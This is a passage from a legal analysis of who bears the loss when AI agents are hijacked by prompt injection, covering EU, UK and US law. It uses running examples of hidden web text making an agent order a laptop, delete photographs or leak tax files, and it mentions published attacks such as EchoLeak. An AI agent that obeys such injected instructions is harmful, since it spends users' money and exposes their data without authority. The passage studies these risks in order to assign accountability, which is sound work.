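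The directive is a greater risk to small developers than to large vendors. If a developer sells consumers an agent built on a vendor's model, and the model is defective, the consumer can claim the whole loss from either company. The directive prohibits contract terms that limit what the injured person can recover, but the developer and the vendor may still divide the cost between themselves by contract. A developer that paid 1,000 consumers €600 each would spend €600,000, and the vendor's liability cap might limit what the developer could recover from the vendor to a year's fees.

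### The leaked tax return

Data protection law covers the loss the Product Liability Directive leaves out. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and the version Britain kept after leaving the EU, a company that decides why and how to use personal data must protect it with appropriate security. The company must report a breach to the regulator within 72 hours of learning about it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk is high, it must also tell the people affected.

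A person who uses an agent for purely household purposes doesn't have these duties, but the vendor may have them for data it handles in a consumer service. The accountancy firm would have them for its clients' files, even if the weakness was in the vendor's model.

Victims can claim compensation for both financial loss and distress. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on hackers' theft of data from Bulgaria's tax agency. It held that a successful attack doesn't prove that an organisation's security was inadequate, but that the organisation has to prove its security was appropriate. It also held that fear of future misuse can be enough for compensation. The Munich consumer would therefore have a plausible claim if the vendor was responsible for the data and couldn't show that its security was appropriate. The compensation would probably be modest unless a criminal used the tax return.

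### The duty to ship without known exploitable vulnerabilities

The Cyber Resilience Act, an EU regulation that applies without national laws, regulates products before anyone suffers a loss. Its main duties begin on 11 December 2027. Makers of software and connected devices will have to assess each product's cybersecurity risks, use the assessment when designing and maintaining the product, and keep it on file for regulators. Products must have secure default settings, limit the damage an attack can do, and reach the market without "known exploitable vulnerabilities".

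That last requirement is hard to apply to prompt injection. The Act defines a vulnerability broadly, as a weakness or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit, and counts it as exploitable if an adversary could use it effectively in practical conditions. Vendors know about prompt injection, have published attacks that work, and expect the weakness to remain. Read literally, the Act would therefore ban every agent that takes instructions in ordinary language and reads outside text, however well its vendor defended it.

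On a narrower reading, prompt injection is a general risk of the technology, as phishing is of email, and only a specific, reproducible way of attacking a particular product would be a known vulnerability. EchoLeak would qualify, because researchers showed how it worked and Microsoft could fix it. The Act's wording gives this reading some support, since the requirement applies "on the basis of" the risk assessment and "where applicable", and the Act's overall aim is a level of security appropriate to the risks. A vendor would have to fix known attack routes and contain the effects of unknown ones, but wouldn't have to prevent every attack.

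The narrower reading is more likely to prevail, because legislators who wanted to ban language-model agents would probably have done so openly. That reading would still make some current practices hard to defend. For example, Anthropic declined to fix LayerX's calendar attack because it was outside the company's threat model. After December 2027, that reason alone wouldn't be enough. A maker would have to explain in its risk assessment why a demonstrated attack wasn't exploitable in practice, or why the requirement didn't apply. A regulator could disagree, and the most serious breaches carry fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

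The requirement for secure defaults could matter even more. Microsoft's decision to ship Copilot Actions switched off fits it well. A vendor would find it harder to justify turning on an agent with broad access to files while leaving its strongest protection off by default, though the Act doesn't require a default that makes the product useless.

Since 11 September 2026, a maker that learns that an attacker is actively exploiting a vulnerability in its product has had to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. It must send a final report within 14 days after a fix or another protective measure is available. It must also inform affected users and, where necessary, tell them what they can do. These duties also cover products that were already on the market by that date.

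These reports could eventually provide better evidence of how often criminals hijack agents. Vendors now hold most of this evidence. But the narrow reading of "vulnerability" would weaken the duty to report. If prompt injection counts only as a general risk, a vendor might decide that an ordinary successful attack didn't exploit any particular vulnerability, and not report it. The vendor might still have to report a severe incident affecting the product's security. The authorities also don't have to publish the reports they receive.

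The Act's reach over cloud services is uncertain. It covers a product and any remote processing that the product needs to perform one of its functions, if the maker designed that processing or had it designed under its responsibility. A browser such as Atlas is software that people install, and its agent can't work without OpenAI's servers, so the Act probably covers both the browser and the processing on those servers. An agent that people use only through a website is more likely to fall outside the Act. OpenAI's dots are harder to classify, because each has its own computer in the cloud but people can also give it tasks through an installed app.

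A further difficulty arises when a developer's app calls another company's model, because the developer didn't design the model or control how it was built. The developer would still have to take care when choosing components from other companies. The Product Liability Directive does cover online software, so the Munich consumer could have a claim over an agent even if the Cyber Resilience Act doesn't regulate it.

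The Act doesn't itself entitle victims to compensation, but a breach could help them claim it under the Product Liability Directive. The court presumes that a product was defective if it fails a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage the victim suffered.

### The AI Act's narrower duty

The EU's AI Act also requires cybersecurity, but mainly for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. These systems must resist outsiders' attempts to alter their behaviour by exploiting weaknesses, including with inputs designed to cause the model to make mistakes. That description covers prompt injection well. But an ordinary shopping or email agent isn't on the high-risk list, so the duty wouldn't help the Munich consumer.

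The duty has also been postponed. The EU's governments approved the change in June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The duty now starts on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as lifts and toys. Since August 2025, providers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had a separate duty to secure those models. The Act's preamble describes that duty largely in terms of leaks, theft and unauthorised access to the model, so it less clearly covers an attacker who misuses an agent through a web page.

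### Testing a risk label against consumer law

The 2019 Digital Content Directive gives consumers a claim when a digital product falls short of what they could reasonably expect. It covers products that people pay for and many that they get in exchange for personal data. The product must be as secure as is normal for its type and as a consumer may reasonably expect, given the vendor's public statements.

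A vendor can sell something less secure only if it specifically tells the consumer, when they enter the contract, that a particular characteristic falls short of the normal standard. The consumer must also accept this expressly and separately from the rest of the contract. The directive's preamble gives ticking a box or pressing a button as examples.

OpenAI's Elevated Risk label, with a switch beside it, only partly meets these conditions. Turning on the switch is a deliberate and separate act, like pressing the button described in the preamble. But the label warns of extra risk without telling consumers that the product is less secure than they are entitled to expect. A consumer who turns on network access might reasonably think they are choosing a feature, not giving up a legal right.

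The timing is a bigger problem for OpenAI. A consumer who subscribed in January and turned on the feature in June didn't accept anything about it when they entered the contract. OpenAI could argue that turning it on created a new agreement or changed the old one, but it would have to show that the consumer understood the click that way. If the feature is on by default, the consumer may not have clicked anything.

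To meet the conditions, a vendor could show the consumer a separate, unticked box before they subscribe. The vendor might explain beside it that strangers can hide instructions in web pages, that the agent may follow them and spend money or disclose files, and that the agent is therefore less secure than people normally expect. Such a notice would be much clearer than a general label, but it would probably reduce sales.

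The vendor may not need the exception, however. It could argue that some risk of prompt injection is normal for agents, so an agent with the usual weakness meets the standard. That argument is strong if rival products are about equally resistant, but weaker if the vendor's model does much worse than others. The Gray Swan results that Anthropic published show large differences between models. Consumers can also point to advertisements that present an agent as fit for everyday work. For a service supplied over time, the vendor has to prove that the service met the standard when the problem appeared.

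If the agent did fall short, the consumer can have the fault corrected and, if that fails, pay less or end the contract. A refund of a €20 subscription would cover little of a €900 loss. The directive leaves compensation for such losses to national law, and German law allows a claim for damages unless the company shows that it wasn't at fault. This may be the Munich consumer's best claim against the vendor for the laptop, but a vendor with extensive testing and several layers of defence might well be able to show that.

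### Unfair terms and the six AI services

The consumer would also have to overcome the vendor's responsibility clause. The EU's 1993 Unfair Contract Terms Directive applies to terms that a consumer couldn't negotiate. A term is unfair if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance between the parties to the consumer's detriment. An unfair term doesn't bind the consumer, though the rest of the contract normally stands. The reading most favourable to the consumer prevails when a term is ambiguous, so a European court would have good reason to find that a hijacked agent wasn't acting "on your behalf".

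*Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examines the consumer terms of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, Mistral's Le Chat and DeepSeek from the viewpoint of someone in the EU. Two people independently answered 59 questions about each service, using 21 documents as they stood on 6 November 2025. A colleague with experience of legal terms then helped settle their disagreements.

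None of the six gave any assurance about performance, stability or accuracy. All made users responsible and liable for their inputs and the system's outputs, while the providers accepted no liability for either. None offered guidance on meeting that responsibility, although users can't inspect the model or the hidden instructions that the provider adds to their requests. The providers could also change the service without notice.

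Pandit and colleagues argue that such terms may be unfair. The 1993 directive lists suspect terms, including those that inappropriately limit a consumer's rights when the supplier performs badly. It also lists terms that let a supplier change the product without a valid reason, or decide for itself whether the product meets the contract. The list is only a guide, so a court would still have to assess each term in context.

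DeepSeek is the clearest case, because its terms applied only Chinese law and sent disputes to China. The other five recognised consumers' local law, several of them through phrases such as "to the extent permitted by law". Pandit and colleagues criticise such phrases because an ordinary consumer can't tell which parts of the disclaimer still apply. Someone might give up a good claim because the contract appears to rule it out.

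The study is strong evidence of what the contracts contained, but weaker evidence that courts would strike them down. It didn't test prompt injection, and liability for an output, such as defamatory text, differs from liability for a purchase the user never requested. The case against a clause that makes the user responsible is arguably stronger when an agent is hijacked, because the user didn't choose the attacker's instruction.

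The study also left out pages that a provider linked to only as information or guidance. Anthropic and Google publish the responsibility clauses for their browser agents on help pages. Before deciding whether such a clause is fair, a court might have to decide whether it is part of the contract. If it isn't, the vendor could cite it only as a warning that the consumer had a chance to read.

### The "users can check" defence

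The German court that held Google liable for false search summaries in June 2026 rejected this appeal to users' vigilance, so other courts may reject it too. Users would have had a lot to check. Tests earlier in the year found mistakes in about 10% of the summaries, which Schneier calculates would mean some 16,000 faulty ones every second.

The closest parallel is an attack that makes an agent give the user false information, such as a criminal's phone number presented as the bank's. A vendor could no longer safely argue that the user should have looked up the number. It could still argue that the case differs because an attacker planted the falsehood, whereas Google's own system produced the errors in its summaries.

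The ruling is less useful for the €900 laptop because it concerned false statements, and an order for goods raises different questions about authority and payment. It may also be overturned on appeal. Schneier argues that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them. That is a good reason to hold an airline to what its chatbot promises, but the same principle, applied strictly, could make someone who runs an agent at home responsible for the laptop. He also asks whether Visa will take responsibility if its AI buys something the customer doesn't want, and why anyone would trust the system otherwise.

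### Consumer law in Britain

The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes producers strictly liable for defective software. Within the UK, only Northern Ireland has to implement it, according to CMS's *Transposition Time*. The rest of the UK has no equivalent. There, the Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers strictly liable for defective goods, which probably don't include online agents. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, has been reviewing the Act, partly because of software and AI.

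A consumer in London whose agent was hijacked in the same way would therefore rely mostly on the Consumer Rights Act 2015. Digital content that a consumer pays for must be of satisfactory quality, fit for its purpose and as described, and the seller can't exclude these duties. A vendor that provides a service must use reasonable care and skill, and it can't exclude that duty or cap its liability at less than the price the consumer paid. It is unclear whether a court would treat an agent as digital content, a service or a mixture of the two.

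A vendor can rely on a warning more easily under British law than under EU law. In Britain, the duty of satisfactory quality doesn't cover a problem that the seller specifically drew to the consumer's attention before the contract, and the consumer doesn't have to accept the problem separately, as EU law requires. A prominent notice about prompt injection on the subscription page could therefore protect a vendor under British law but not under EU law. A label that appears only when the consumer turns on a feature months later would come too late under either law.

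The Act also has a rule that covers the deleted photographs. If digital content damages a consumer's device or other digital content, the supplier must repair the damage or pay compensation if reasonable care and skill would have prevented that kind of damage. The rule applies even to free products, as long as they are supplied under a contract. But the consumer has to show a lack of care, which would not be necessary under strict liability in Germany. The vendor can try to exclude this liability by contract, but the exclusion must pass a fairness test much like the EU's.

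The same fairness test applies to responsibility clauses and to caps above the price paid. A £240 cap on a subscription that cost £240 wouldn't automatically be fair if the agent could spend thousands. Few people would go to court over this, but the Competition and Markets Authority may act instead. Since April 2025, it has been able to decide for itself that a company has broken consumer law, including the rules on unfair terms, and to fine it up to 10% of worldwide turnover.

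These protections don't cover the accountancy firm, because it isn't a consumer. It could argue that a disclaimer is unreasonable under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, which covers standard terms between businesses. But the Act exempts many international contracts, so it may not help a British firm that buys directly from an American vendor.

### Secure-by-design codes

The British government has relied mostly on voluntary codes to make software secure by design, so that customers don't have to add the protection themselves. Its AI Cyber Security Code of Practice, published in January 2025, lists indirect prompt injection among the risks that distinguish AI from other software. The code has 13 principles, mainly for organisations that build AI systems, run them or control their data. Under one provision, an AI system should have only the permissions on other systems that it needs to function,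 and someone should assess the risk of granting them. In the Munich example, this would have denied a shopping task access to the photographs and the tax return.

A second code, for software in general, followed in May 2025. Its 14 principles cover secure development, updates and communication with customers. Britain does have binding security rules for consumer devices such as smart speakers and cameras. Since April 2024 these rules have banned universal default passwords and required manufacturers to say how to report a flaw and how long they will provide security updates. They apply to physical products, so they do not cover an agent that people download or use online.

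Consumers can't claim compensation just because a vendor ignored a voluntary code. But they could cite the code as evidence of what reasonable care and skill requires, which may be the hardest thing to prove in a British claim over the deleted photographs. If the vendor had followed the code and the attack still succeeded, the vendor could cite the code in its defence, and the consumer would probably bear the loss.

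## United States law: contracts that usually hold and bills that would void them

An American who loses money to a hijacked agent has fewer claims against the vendor than a European does, because American courts usually enforce software companies' liability disclaimers. Members of Congress have proposed four relevant bills, but only the AI LEAD Act clearly covers both the customer's financial loss and the contract terms that block a claim. None of the bills has become law, and any that haven't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

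If the bank refuses a refund under the payment rules, the customer whose agent ordered a $900 laptop instead of a $60 battery can try to recover the money from the vendor. That attempt has to start with the contract.

### Why "as is" terms usually hold

State law governs most of these contracts. Nearly every state has adopted Article 2 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law on the sale of goods. Article 2 automatically adds certain promises to a sale, such as that the goods are fit for their ordinary purpose. A seller can exclude these promises with words like "as is" and can limit the damages it will pay. Courts have often applied these rules to packaged software. For online services they tend to use general contract law, which adds even fewer promises, so a vendor's disclaimer usually holds there too.

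Courts apply such terms strictly. A building contractor, M.A. Mortenson, submitted a bid that was $1.95 million too low because of a bug in Timberline Software's program. Timberline already knew about the bug and had sent a newer version to some other customers. In 2000 the Washington Supreme Court nevertheless enforced the licence, which limited Timberline's liability to the fees Mortenson had paid. An AI vendor that has publicly warned about prompt injection is in a better position than Timberline was.

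But the customer must have agreed to the terms. American courts generally look for a reasonably noticeable link to the terms and an act that signals agreement, such as clicking a button. OpenAI's Terms of Use, which people accept when they open an account, should normally meet this standard. As in Europe, the responsibility clauses on Anthropic's and Google's help pages may not be part of the contract.

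A court can also refuse to enforce an unconscionable term, which usually means one that is unfair both in how it was agreed to and in what it does. A consumer who had to accept standard terms can easily show some unfairness in the agreement process, so the dispute is mostly about whether the term itself is unfair. Under Article 2, a limit on compensation for injuries from consumer goods is presumed unconscionable, but a limit on commercial losses is not. A free user would struggle to show that OpenAI's $100 cap is unconscionable. A subscriber would have a better argument if the vendor had advertised the agent for shopping and the agent then spent thousands of dollars.

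California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, also voids contract terms that excuse fraud or wilful harm, and its courts generally won't let a company excuse its own gross negligence in advance. OpenAI's consumer terms, unlike its business terms, have no exception for gross negligence, but a California court might apply one anyway.

### Financial losses and arbitration

A customer with no claim under the contract might sue the vendor for negligence. Most states restrict these suits through the economic loss rule, which generally prevents people from recovering purely financial losses. The rule exists partly because businesses should settle financial risks in their contracts, and partly because a single accident could otherwise create claims from an almost unlimited number of people. In 2019, for example, the California Supreme Court rejected claims by businesses that had lost customers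 when a gas leak near Los Angeles drove residents away, because the leak had not injured the owners or damaged their property.

The $900 is a purely financial loss, so this rule is a serious obstacle. The accountancy firm's clients might have a stronger claim over their leaked tax files. In 2018 the Pennsylvania Supreme Court let employees of UPMC, a hospital group, sue it for negligence after criminals stole their data and used some of it to file false tax returns. The court held that UPMC had a duty to protect the data that didn't depend on any contract. But UPMC had collected the data itself, so the clients would find it easier to sue the firm than the vendor. Courts in other states have also been less willing to allow such claims.

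Many customers also can't take a claim to court. The Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 requires courts to enforce agreements to arbitrate disputes. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), a California couple sought a class action over $30.22 in sales tax on phones that AT&T had advertised as free. Their contract required individual arbitration, which California courts regarded as unconscionable for small consumer claims. The Supreme Court held that the federal act overrode California's rule, so OpenAI's ban on class actions will usually hold too.

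### What the Federal Trade Commission can do

The vendor's terms don't bind the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can act against companies for deceptive or unfair practices. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate subcommittee in September 2026 that the FTC's powers and state tort law could be used to hold AI companies accountable, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

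The FTC treats a practice as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decision. A vendor that advertised its agent as safe for shopping and mentioned prompt injection only on a help page would risk a deception claim, because the FTC doesn't accept small print as a correction to a misleading headline. The risk is much lower for vendors that warn openly.

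Unfairness fits prompt injection better. The FTC has to show that a practice causes substantial injury, that consumers can't reasonably avoid it, and that its benefits don't outweigh the harm. Hidden text is hard for consumers to avoid, but the vendor would answer that they could have stayed logged out or left the feature off, and that agents save millions of people time. The FTC has already used this power against companies with weak data security. In 2015, a federal appeals court confirmed that it could do so in a case against the hotel group Wyndham, whose systems hackers had broken into three times.

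The FTC can't take up every customer's case, though, and it has had more trouble winning refunds since a 2021 Supreme Court ruling, except where a company broke a specific rule. Customers can't sue under the FTC Act themselves, but many states have similar laws that allow private claims.

Its chair, Andrew Ferguson, said at a Reuters event on 25 September 2026 that he would resist describing agents as actors with wills of their own. If someone tells a tool to do something and it does it, he argued, nobody asks what to do about the tool. Hennis (2026), who reports the remarks in *Why AI Agent Liability Follows The Instruction*, takes them to mean that responsibility belongs to whoever gave the instruction, which will often be the business using the agent.

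Ferguson's principle works badly for an injected purchase, because both the customer, who asked for a battery, and the attacker, who asked for a laptop, gave the agent instructions. It rightly makes the attacker responsible, but that is of little use if nobody can find the attacker, and it doesn't help divide the loss between the vendor and the customer. Neither the principle nor his other suggestion is a rule, but the suggestion may matter more to victims. He thought the FTC's power over companies that fail to disclose data breaches could extend to AI developers, who hold most of the evidence about attacks.

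### What a prominent warning defeats

American product liability law treats a missing warning and a bad design as separate faults. A vendor that warned prominently about prompt injection has a strong defence against a claim that it failed to warn. The customer could still argue that the warning was inadequate, for example because it appeared only on a help page or left out how often attacks succeed.

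The warning is much weaker protection against a design claim. In *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez* (1998), a mechanic put a 16-inch tyre on a 16.5-inch rim, despite a conspicuous label telling him never to do so, and the tyre exploded. The Texas Supreme Court upheld the verdict against the manufacturer because a safer design was available and competitors were already using it. The court followed the Third Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American law, under which a warning is no substitute for a safer design that the maker could reasonably have adopted.

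Some courts still use an older rule, under which a product isn't defective if it is safe for anyone who follows the warning. Vendors would find it awkward to rely on that rule because users can't watch for text they don't see, whereas a mechanic can check the size of a rim. The vendor would have to point to its broader advice, such as keeping the agent out of accounts with stored cards.

To win the design claim, the customer would have to propose an alternative design. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode shows that a more restricted agent is possible, but OpenAI could reasonably answer that the mode removes the features the customer wanted. The approval screen in ChatGPT Wallet and a spending limit enforced by the software are better examples, because they still let people shop. If the agent could buy a $900 laptop without either, the customer could argue that a cheap and practical safeguard was missing.

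Even a good design claim faces two more obstacles. A court might not treat an agent as a product, although a judge allowed a product liability claim over a chatbot to proceed in *Garcia v. Character.AI*, according to UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*. The economic loss rule also restricts product liability claims for purely financial losses. The design argument would therefore be most useful to someone who suffered physical harm, such as a patient injured when a hijacked agent changed the settings on a medical device.

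Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, questions whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care can't eliminate the danger from agents. That doubt applies to the prompt injection risk that remains despite safeguards.

### California's AB 316

California's AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. If an agent simply misunderstood the request for a battery, the vendor couldn't escape liability by saying that the agent had chosen the laptop on its own.

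AB 316 does less for victims of prompt injection. The vendor could blame the attacker instead of the agent's autonomy, because the law still lets defendants argue about causation and other people's fault. The law also applies to users, so if the clients of a California accountancy firm sued over their tax files, the firm couldn't blame its agent's autonomy either. The law doesn't create a new claim or void any contract term, so the customer still has to overcome the disclaimer and the economic loss rule.

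The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, quoted by PYMNTS, expects that courts may examine a disclaimer closely if the party relying on it designed or controlled the agent in practice. This is only a forecast, but such scrutiny would help the customer, since the vendor controls the model's resistance to attacks.

### Secure by design, from a liability proposal to voluntary promises

In March 2023 the Biden administration's National Cybersecurity Strategy called for a law that would make software companies liable when they failed to take reasonable precautions. The law would stop makers with market power from disclaiming all liability by contract, require more care in high-risk uses, and include a safe harbour for companies that developed their software securely. The strategy's reasoning was close to Calabresi's, in that it placed responsibility on the companies best able to prevent harm and not on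 the users who often suffered it.

Congress never passed that law, so the government relied on persuasion and its own purchasing. In May 2024 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency launched a Secure by Design pledge for companies to make improvements such as reducing default passwords and expanding multi-factor authentication. The pledge was voluntary and gave customers no claim if a company fell short. The government also required its software suppliers to attest that they followed secure development practices. President Biden strengthened that requirement in January 2025, but President Trump dropped the additions in June. In January 2026 the White House budget office let each agency decide whether to ask for attestations.

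AI companies have continued to make voluntary promises under Trump. On 29 September 2026, AI executives signed a White House document that set out layers of controls and audits for their companies to adopt. Roll Call reported that Trump called it "morally binding", but a customer couldn't sue to enforce it.

Some lawmakers want binding standards. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, proposed security standards for companies with AI agents (Sabin, 2026, *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents*). In September, Stan (2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*) reported that Senate negotiators were working on a duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models. Their draft would also override state AI laws, which could put AB 316 at risk.

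Another draft bill, the Trump America AI Act of March 2026, would require developers and deployers to take care to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). Vendors would have difficulty arguing that prompt injection is unforeseeable, because they have warned about it for years. But under a duty of care, the customer still bears the loss if the vendor was careful.

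### The AI LEAD Act

The bill closest to the 2023 proposal is the AI LEAD Act (S. 2937), sponsored by Senators Richard Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican. It dates from 29 September 2025 and went to the Senate Judiciary Committee, according to congress.wiki.

The *AI LEAD Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, would treat AI systems as products and let people claim for financial injury, so the economic loss rule would no longer be an obstacle to recovering the $900. The "developer" liable under the bill can be anyone who designs, produces, owns or substantially modifies an AI system. That covers both the vendor and a software company that builds its own agent on the vendor's model.

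A customer could base a claim on any of four grounds:

- careless design
- a careless failure to give adequate instructions or warnings
- breach of an express warranty, meaning a specific promise or description
- a defective condition that made the product unreasonably dangerous, even if the developer had taken all possible care

To win a claim of careless design, the customer must prove that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided a foreseeable risk, and that the product wasn't reasonably safe without it. The comparison applies as of the time of sale or distribution, so a safeguard the vendor invented later wouldn't count. The customer doesn't need an alternative if the design was "manifestly unreasonable". That exception might cover an agent that could spend any amount from a stored card without confirmation and had never been tested against attacks, but almost certainly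 not an agent with several layers of safeguards.

It is less clear whether someone suing over an unreasonably dangerous product must also prove an alternative design. The requirement refers to the section on careless design, but it describes claims that a product is "unreasonably dangerous", a term from strict liability. If the requirement doesn't apply, the vendor could owe the $900 even though nobody knows how to build a model that resists every attack. Vendors would therefore argue strongly that it does apply.

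The bill would also let a court infer a defect without proof of exactly what went wrong, if defects ordinarily cause that kind of incident and this one didn't result solely from something else. The vendor would blame the attacker. The customer could answer that the attacker wasn't the sole cause, since the attack worked only because the agent treated a product page as an instruction.

Under the bill, a vendor that warned users could still be liable for a bad design, because design and warnings are treated separately. The vendor also couldn't easily rely on the rule that nobody has to warn of an "open and obvious" risk, because whether a risk is obvious would depend on what an ordinary user knows.

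### How the LEAD Act would change the contract

Under the LEAD Act, a developer couldn't enforce a term that waives a customer's rights, prohibits a forum or procedure, or "unreasonably limits liability", whether the term is in a consumer agreement or a contract with a deployer. Class-action bans would probably fail because they prohibit a procedure, and compulsory arbitration clauses would probably fail because they keep the customer out of an ordinary court. Vendors would argue that the Federal Arbitration Act still protects their clauses. Congress can override that law, but it would be wise to mention arbitration by name in the new one.

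The word "unreasonably" leaves some caps in place. A judge might accept a cap that two large companies had negotiated in return for a lower price. OpenAI's cap of $100 or a year's fees would be harder to defend against a customer who had no chance to negotiate and whose agent could spend far more than that. The bill gives no figure or formula, so the parties would have to argue case by case about whether a cap is reasonable.

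The customer could also recover reasonable legal fees, which would make a $900 claim far more practical to bring. Customers hit by the same attack could sue as a class.

Businesses would gain less, because the bill gives the right to sue to individuals, classes of individuals and attorneys general. The relevant section is headed "harm to business or consumer", but the accountancy firm apparently couldn't sue under the bill itself. It might still benefit from the ban on unreasonable caps if it sued the vendor under state law.

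The bill treats even someone who runs an agent at home as a "deployer", but a deployer is generally liable only after substantially modifying the product or intentionally misusing it. A use that the developer intended never counts as misuse. This protects ordinary users but gives vendors a reason to describe the intended use narrowly. For example, Anthropic advises against using its browser agent on sites with other people's personal information, and a court could treat that advice as a limit on the intended use. If a vendor doesn't specify an intended use, the court would infer one from the target market and method of distribution, which would help customers who used the agent as advertised.

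If the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the deployer may have to pay in its place and then claim the money back. This protects victims when the developer is a foreign company that ignores American courts, but it could leave a small business with large damages to pay.

### The AI AGENT Act

Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced the AI AGENT Act (S. 5051) on 21 July 2026. Its main purpose is to promote competition. It would require large platforms to admit user-authorised agents on the same terms as the users themselves. It would also hold agents to a "duty of loyalty" to the user, according to a summary from his office (2026).

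Davis Wright Tremaine describes the bill's duties as non-waivable. The provider would have to protect the user's data, follow the user's instructions and expectations, avoid foreseeable harm, keep auditable records, and act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person. An agent that orders a laptop when the user asked for a battery hasn't followed instructions, but a provider with strong defences could argue that it acted prudently. The firm also notes that the bill doesn't allocate the loss when an authenticated agent acts without authority, and gives prompt injection as one way this could happen.

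The customer's best recourse under this bill would be the FTC, which would register providers and could remove those that broke the rules. A breach would count as a violation of an FTC rule, for which the agency can seek refunds as well as penalties. The records would also help the customer prove what they had asked for. However, a provider certified by a recognised body would be presumed to have complied unless someone proved otherwise.

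The bill may not apply to the battery purchase. It is written for agents that enter a platform through a separate connection and doesn't address agents that control the user's browser, such as Atlas, Claude in Chrome and Google's auto browse. Davis Wright Tremaine described the bill as pending in the Senate Commerce Committee.

### The Hawley–Murphy bill and the CLAIM Act

The AI Agent Accountability Act, from Hawley and the Democratic senator Chris Murphy, would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, according to a Taiwanese news report by 葉 (2026), *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*. An agent's operator would face criminal and civil liability if they knew it would recklessly cause hacking damage. A developer would be liable if it failed to build in reasonable safeguards and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack.

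That would do little for the customer with the laptop. The agent used a shop account that the customer had connected, so it didn't obviously hack anything, and the bill isn't a general law on unwanted purchases. The bill could matter if the hidden text made the agent break into another company's systems. The victim might then have a claim against the vendor for weak safeguards, and possibly against a user who went ahead despite knowing the danger.

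Reports differ on whether the bill has been introduced. On 1 October 2026, two days after Hawley announced it, Roll Call described it as upcoming. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reported the same day that the senators had introduced it.

Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released her Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on 7 October. It is a discussion draft, according to its announcement on Targeted News Service, so it has not begun the legislative process. It would hold developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*. Such a rule would cover residual risk, because a vendor couldn't avoid liability by proving that its defences were good.

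The draft bill may not help the customer who bought the agent. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) describes the draft as making it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, and the customer may not count as a third party because they have a contract with the vendor. The accountancy firm's clients and an honest shop that loses a sale to a reversed payment are third parties, since they never agreed to the vendor's terms.

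| Bill | Latest reported status | Likely effect on the $900 purchase |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Introduced September 2025; Senate Judiciary Committee | The customer could claim the money despite an unreasonable cap, but might have to prove that a safer design was available |
| AI AGENT Act | Introduced July 2026; Senate Commerce Committee | The provider would owe duties that it couldn't disclaim, but the bill doesn't decide who bears the loss |
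| AI Agent Accountability Act | Announced September 2026; reports conflict on whether the senators have introduced it | Probably none, because the agent didn't hack anything |
| CLAIM Act | Discussion draft, October 2026 | The vendor could have to pay without having been careless, if the draft protects customers as well as third parties |

States could act without waiting for Congress. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, has published a model bill for state legislatures. The institute argues that AI companies use business contracts to push responsibility onto smaller firms that can barely test or fix the AI model, and its bill would void such terms.

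### The administration's preference for lawsuits

The Trump administration has said it prefers liability to new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best guarantee of safety is for creators to be liable "for what they build and generate". David Sacks, who formerly led White House AI policy, also argues that existing liability law works better than regulation, as Stanciuc reports from Bloomberg.

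If the administration means existing law, Bessent's principle is a weak guarantee for customers, because that law lets vendors disclaim most of the liability he is relying on. The principle would have real effect only if Congress restricted disclaimers and allowed claims for financial losses, as the LEAD Act would.

It also conflicts with a White House framework from earlier in 2026. According to The Fulcrum, the framework opposes holding AI developers responsible when a third party misuses their tools, and asks Congress to avoid open-ended liability. The first position is probably aimed at criminals who use a chatbot to plan a crime, but vendors could describe prompt injection as third-party misuse too. A law with that exemption might protect them from prompt injection claims unless it distinguished between an attacker who uses the vendor's product and one who hijacks a customer's product.

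Legal scholars doubt that existing law is enough, but they worry mostly about agents that act without any human wrongdoer. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, told Bloomberg that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a human and leave nobody liable. *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (Weil, 2026) calls for three changes to make AI companies answer for their systems' conduct. Ohm told the senators that hacking laws can be hard to apply because they require proof of intent, and he urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers. In a prompt injection, the attacker plainly has intent, and the difficulty is holding anyone else liable.

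Anthropic has warned investors that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*). Companies disclose risks to investors partly to protect themselves from later lawsuits, so the warning is not an admission that Anthropic would lose. But the responsibility clause on Anthropic's help page does not indicate that the law might be unsettled, so a user who read only that page could easily give up a claim that Anthropic considers arguable.

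### Suits over agents

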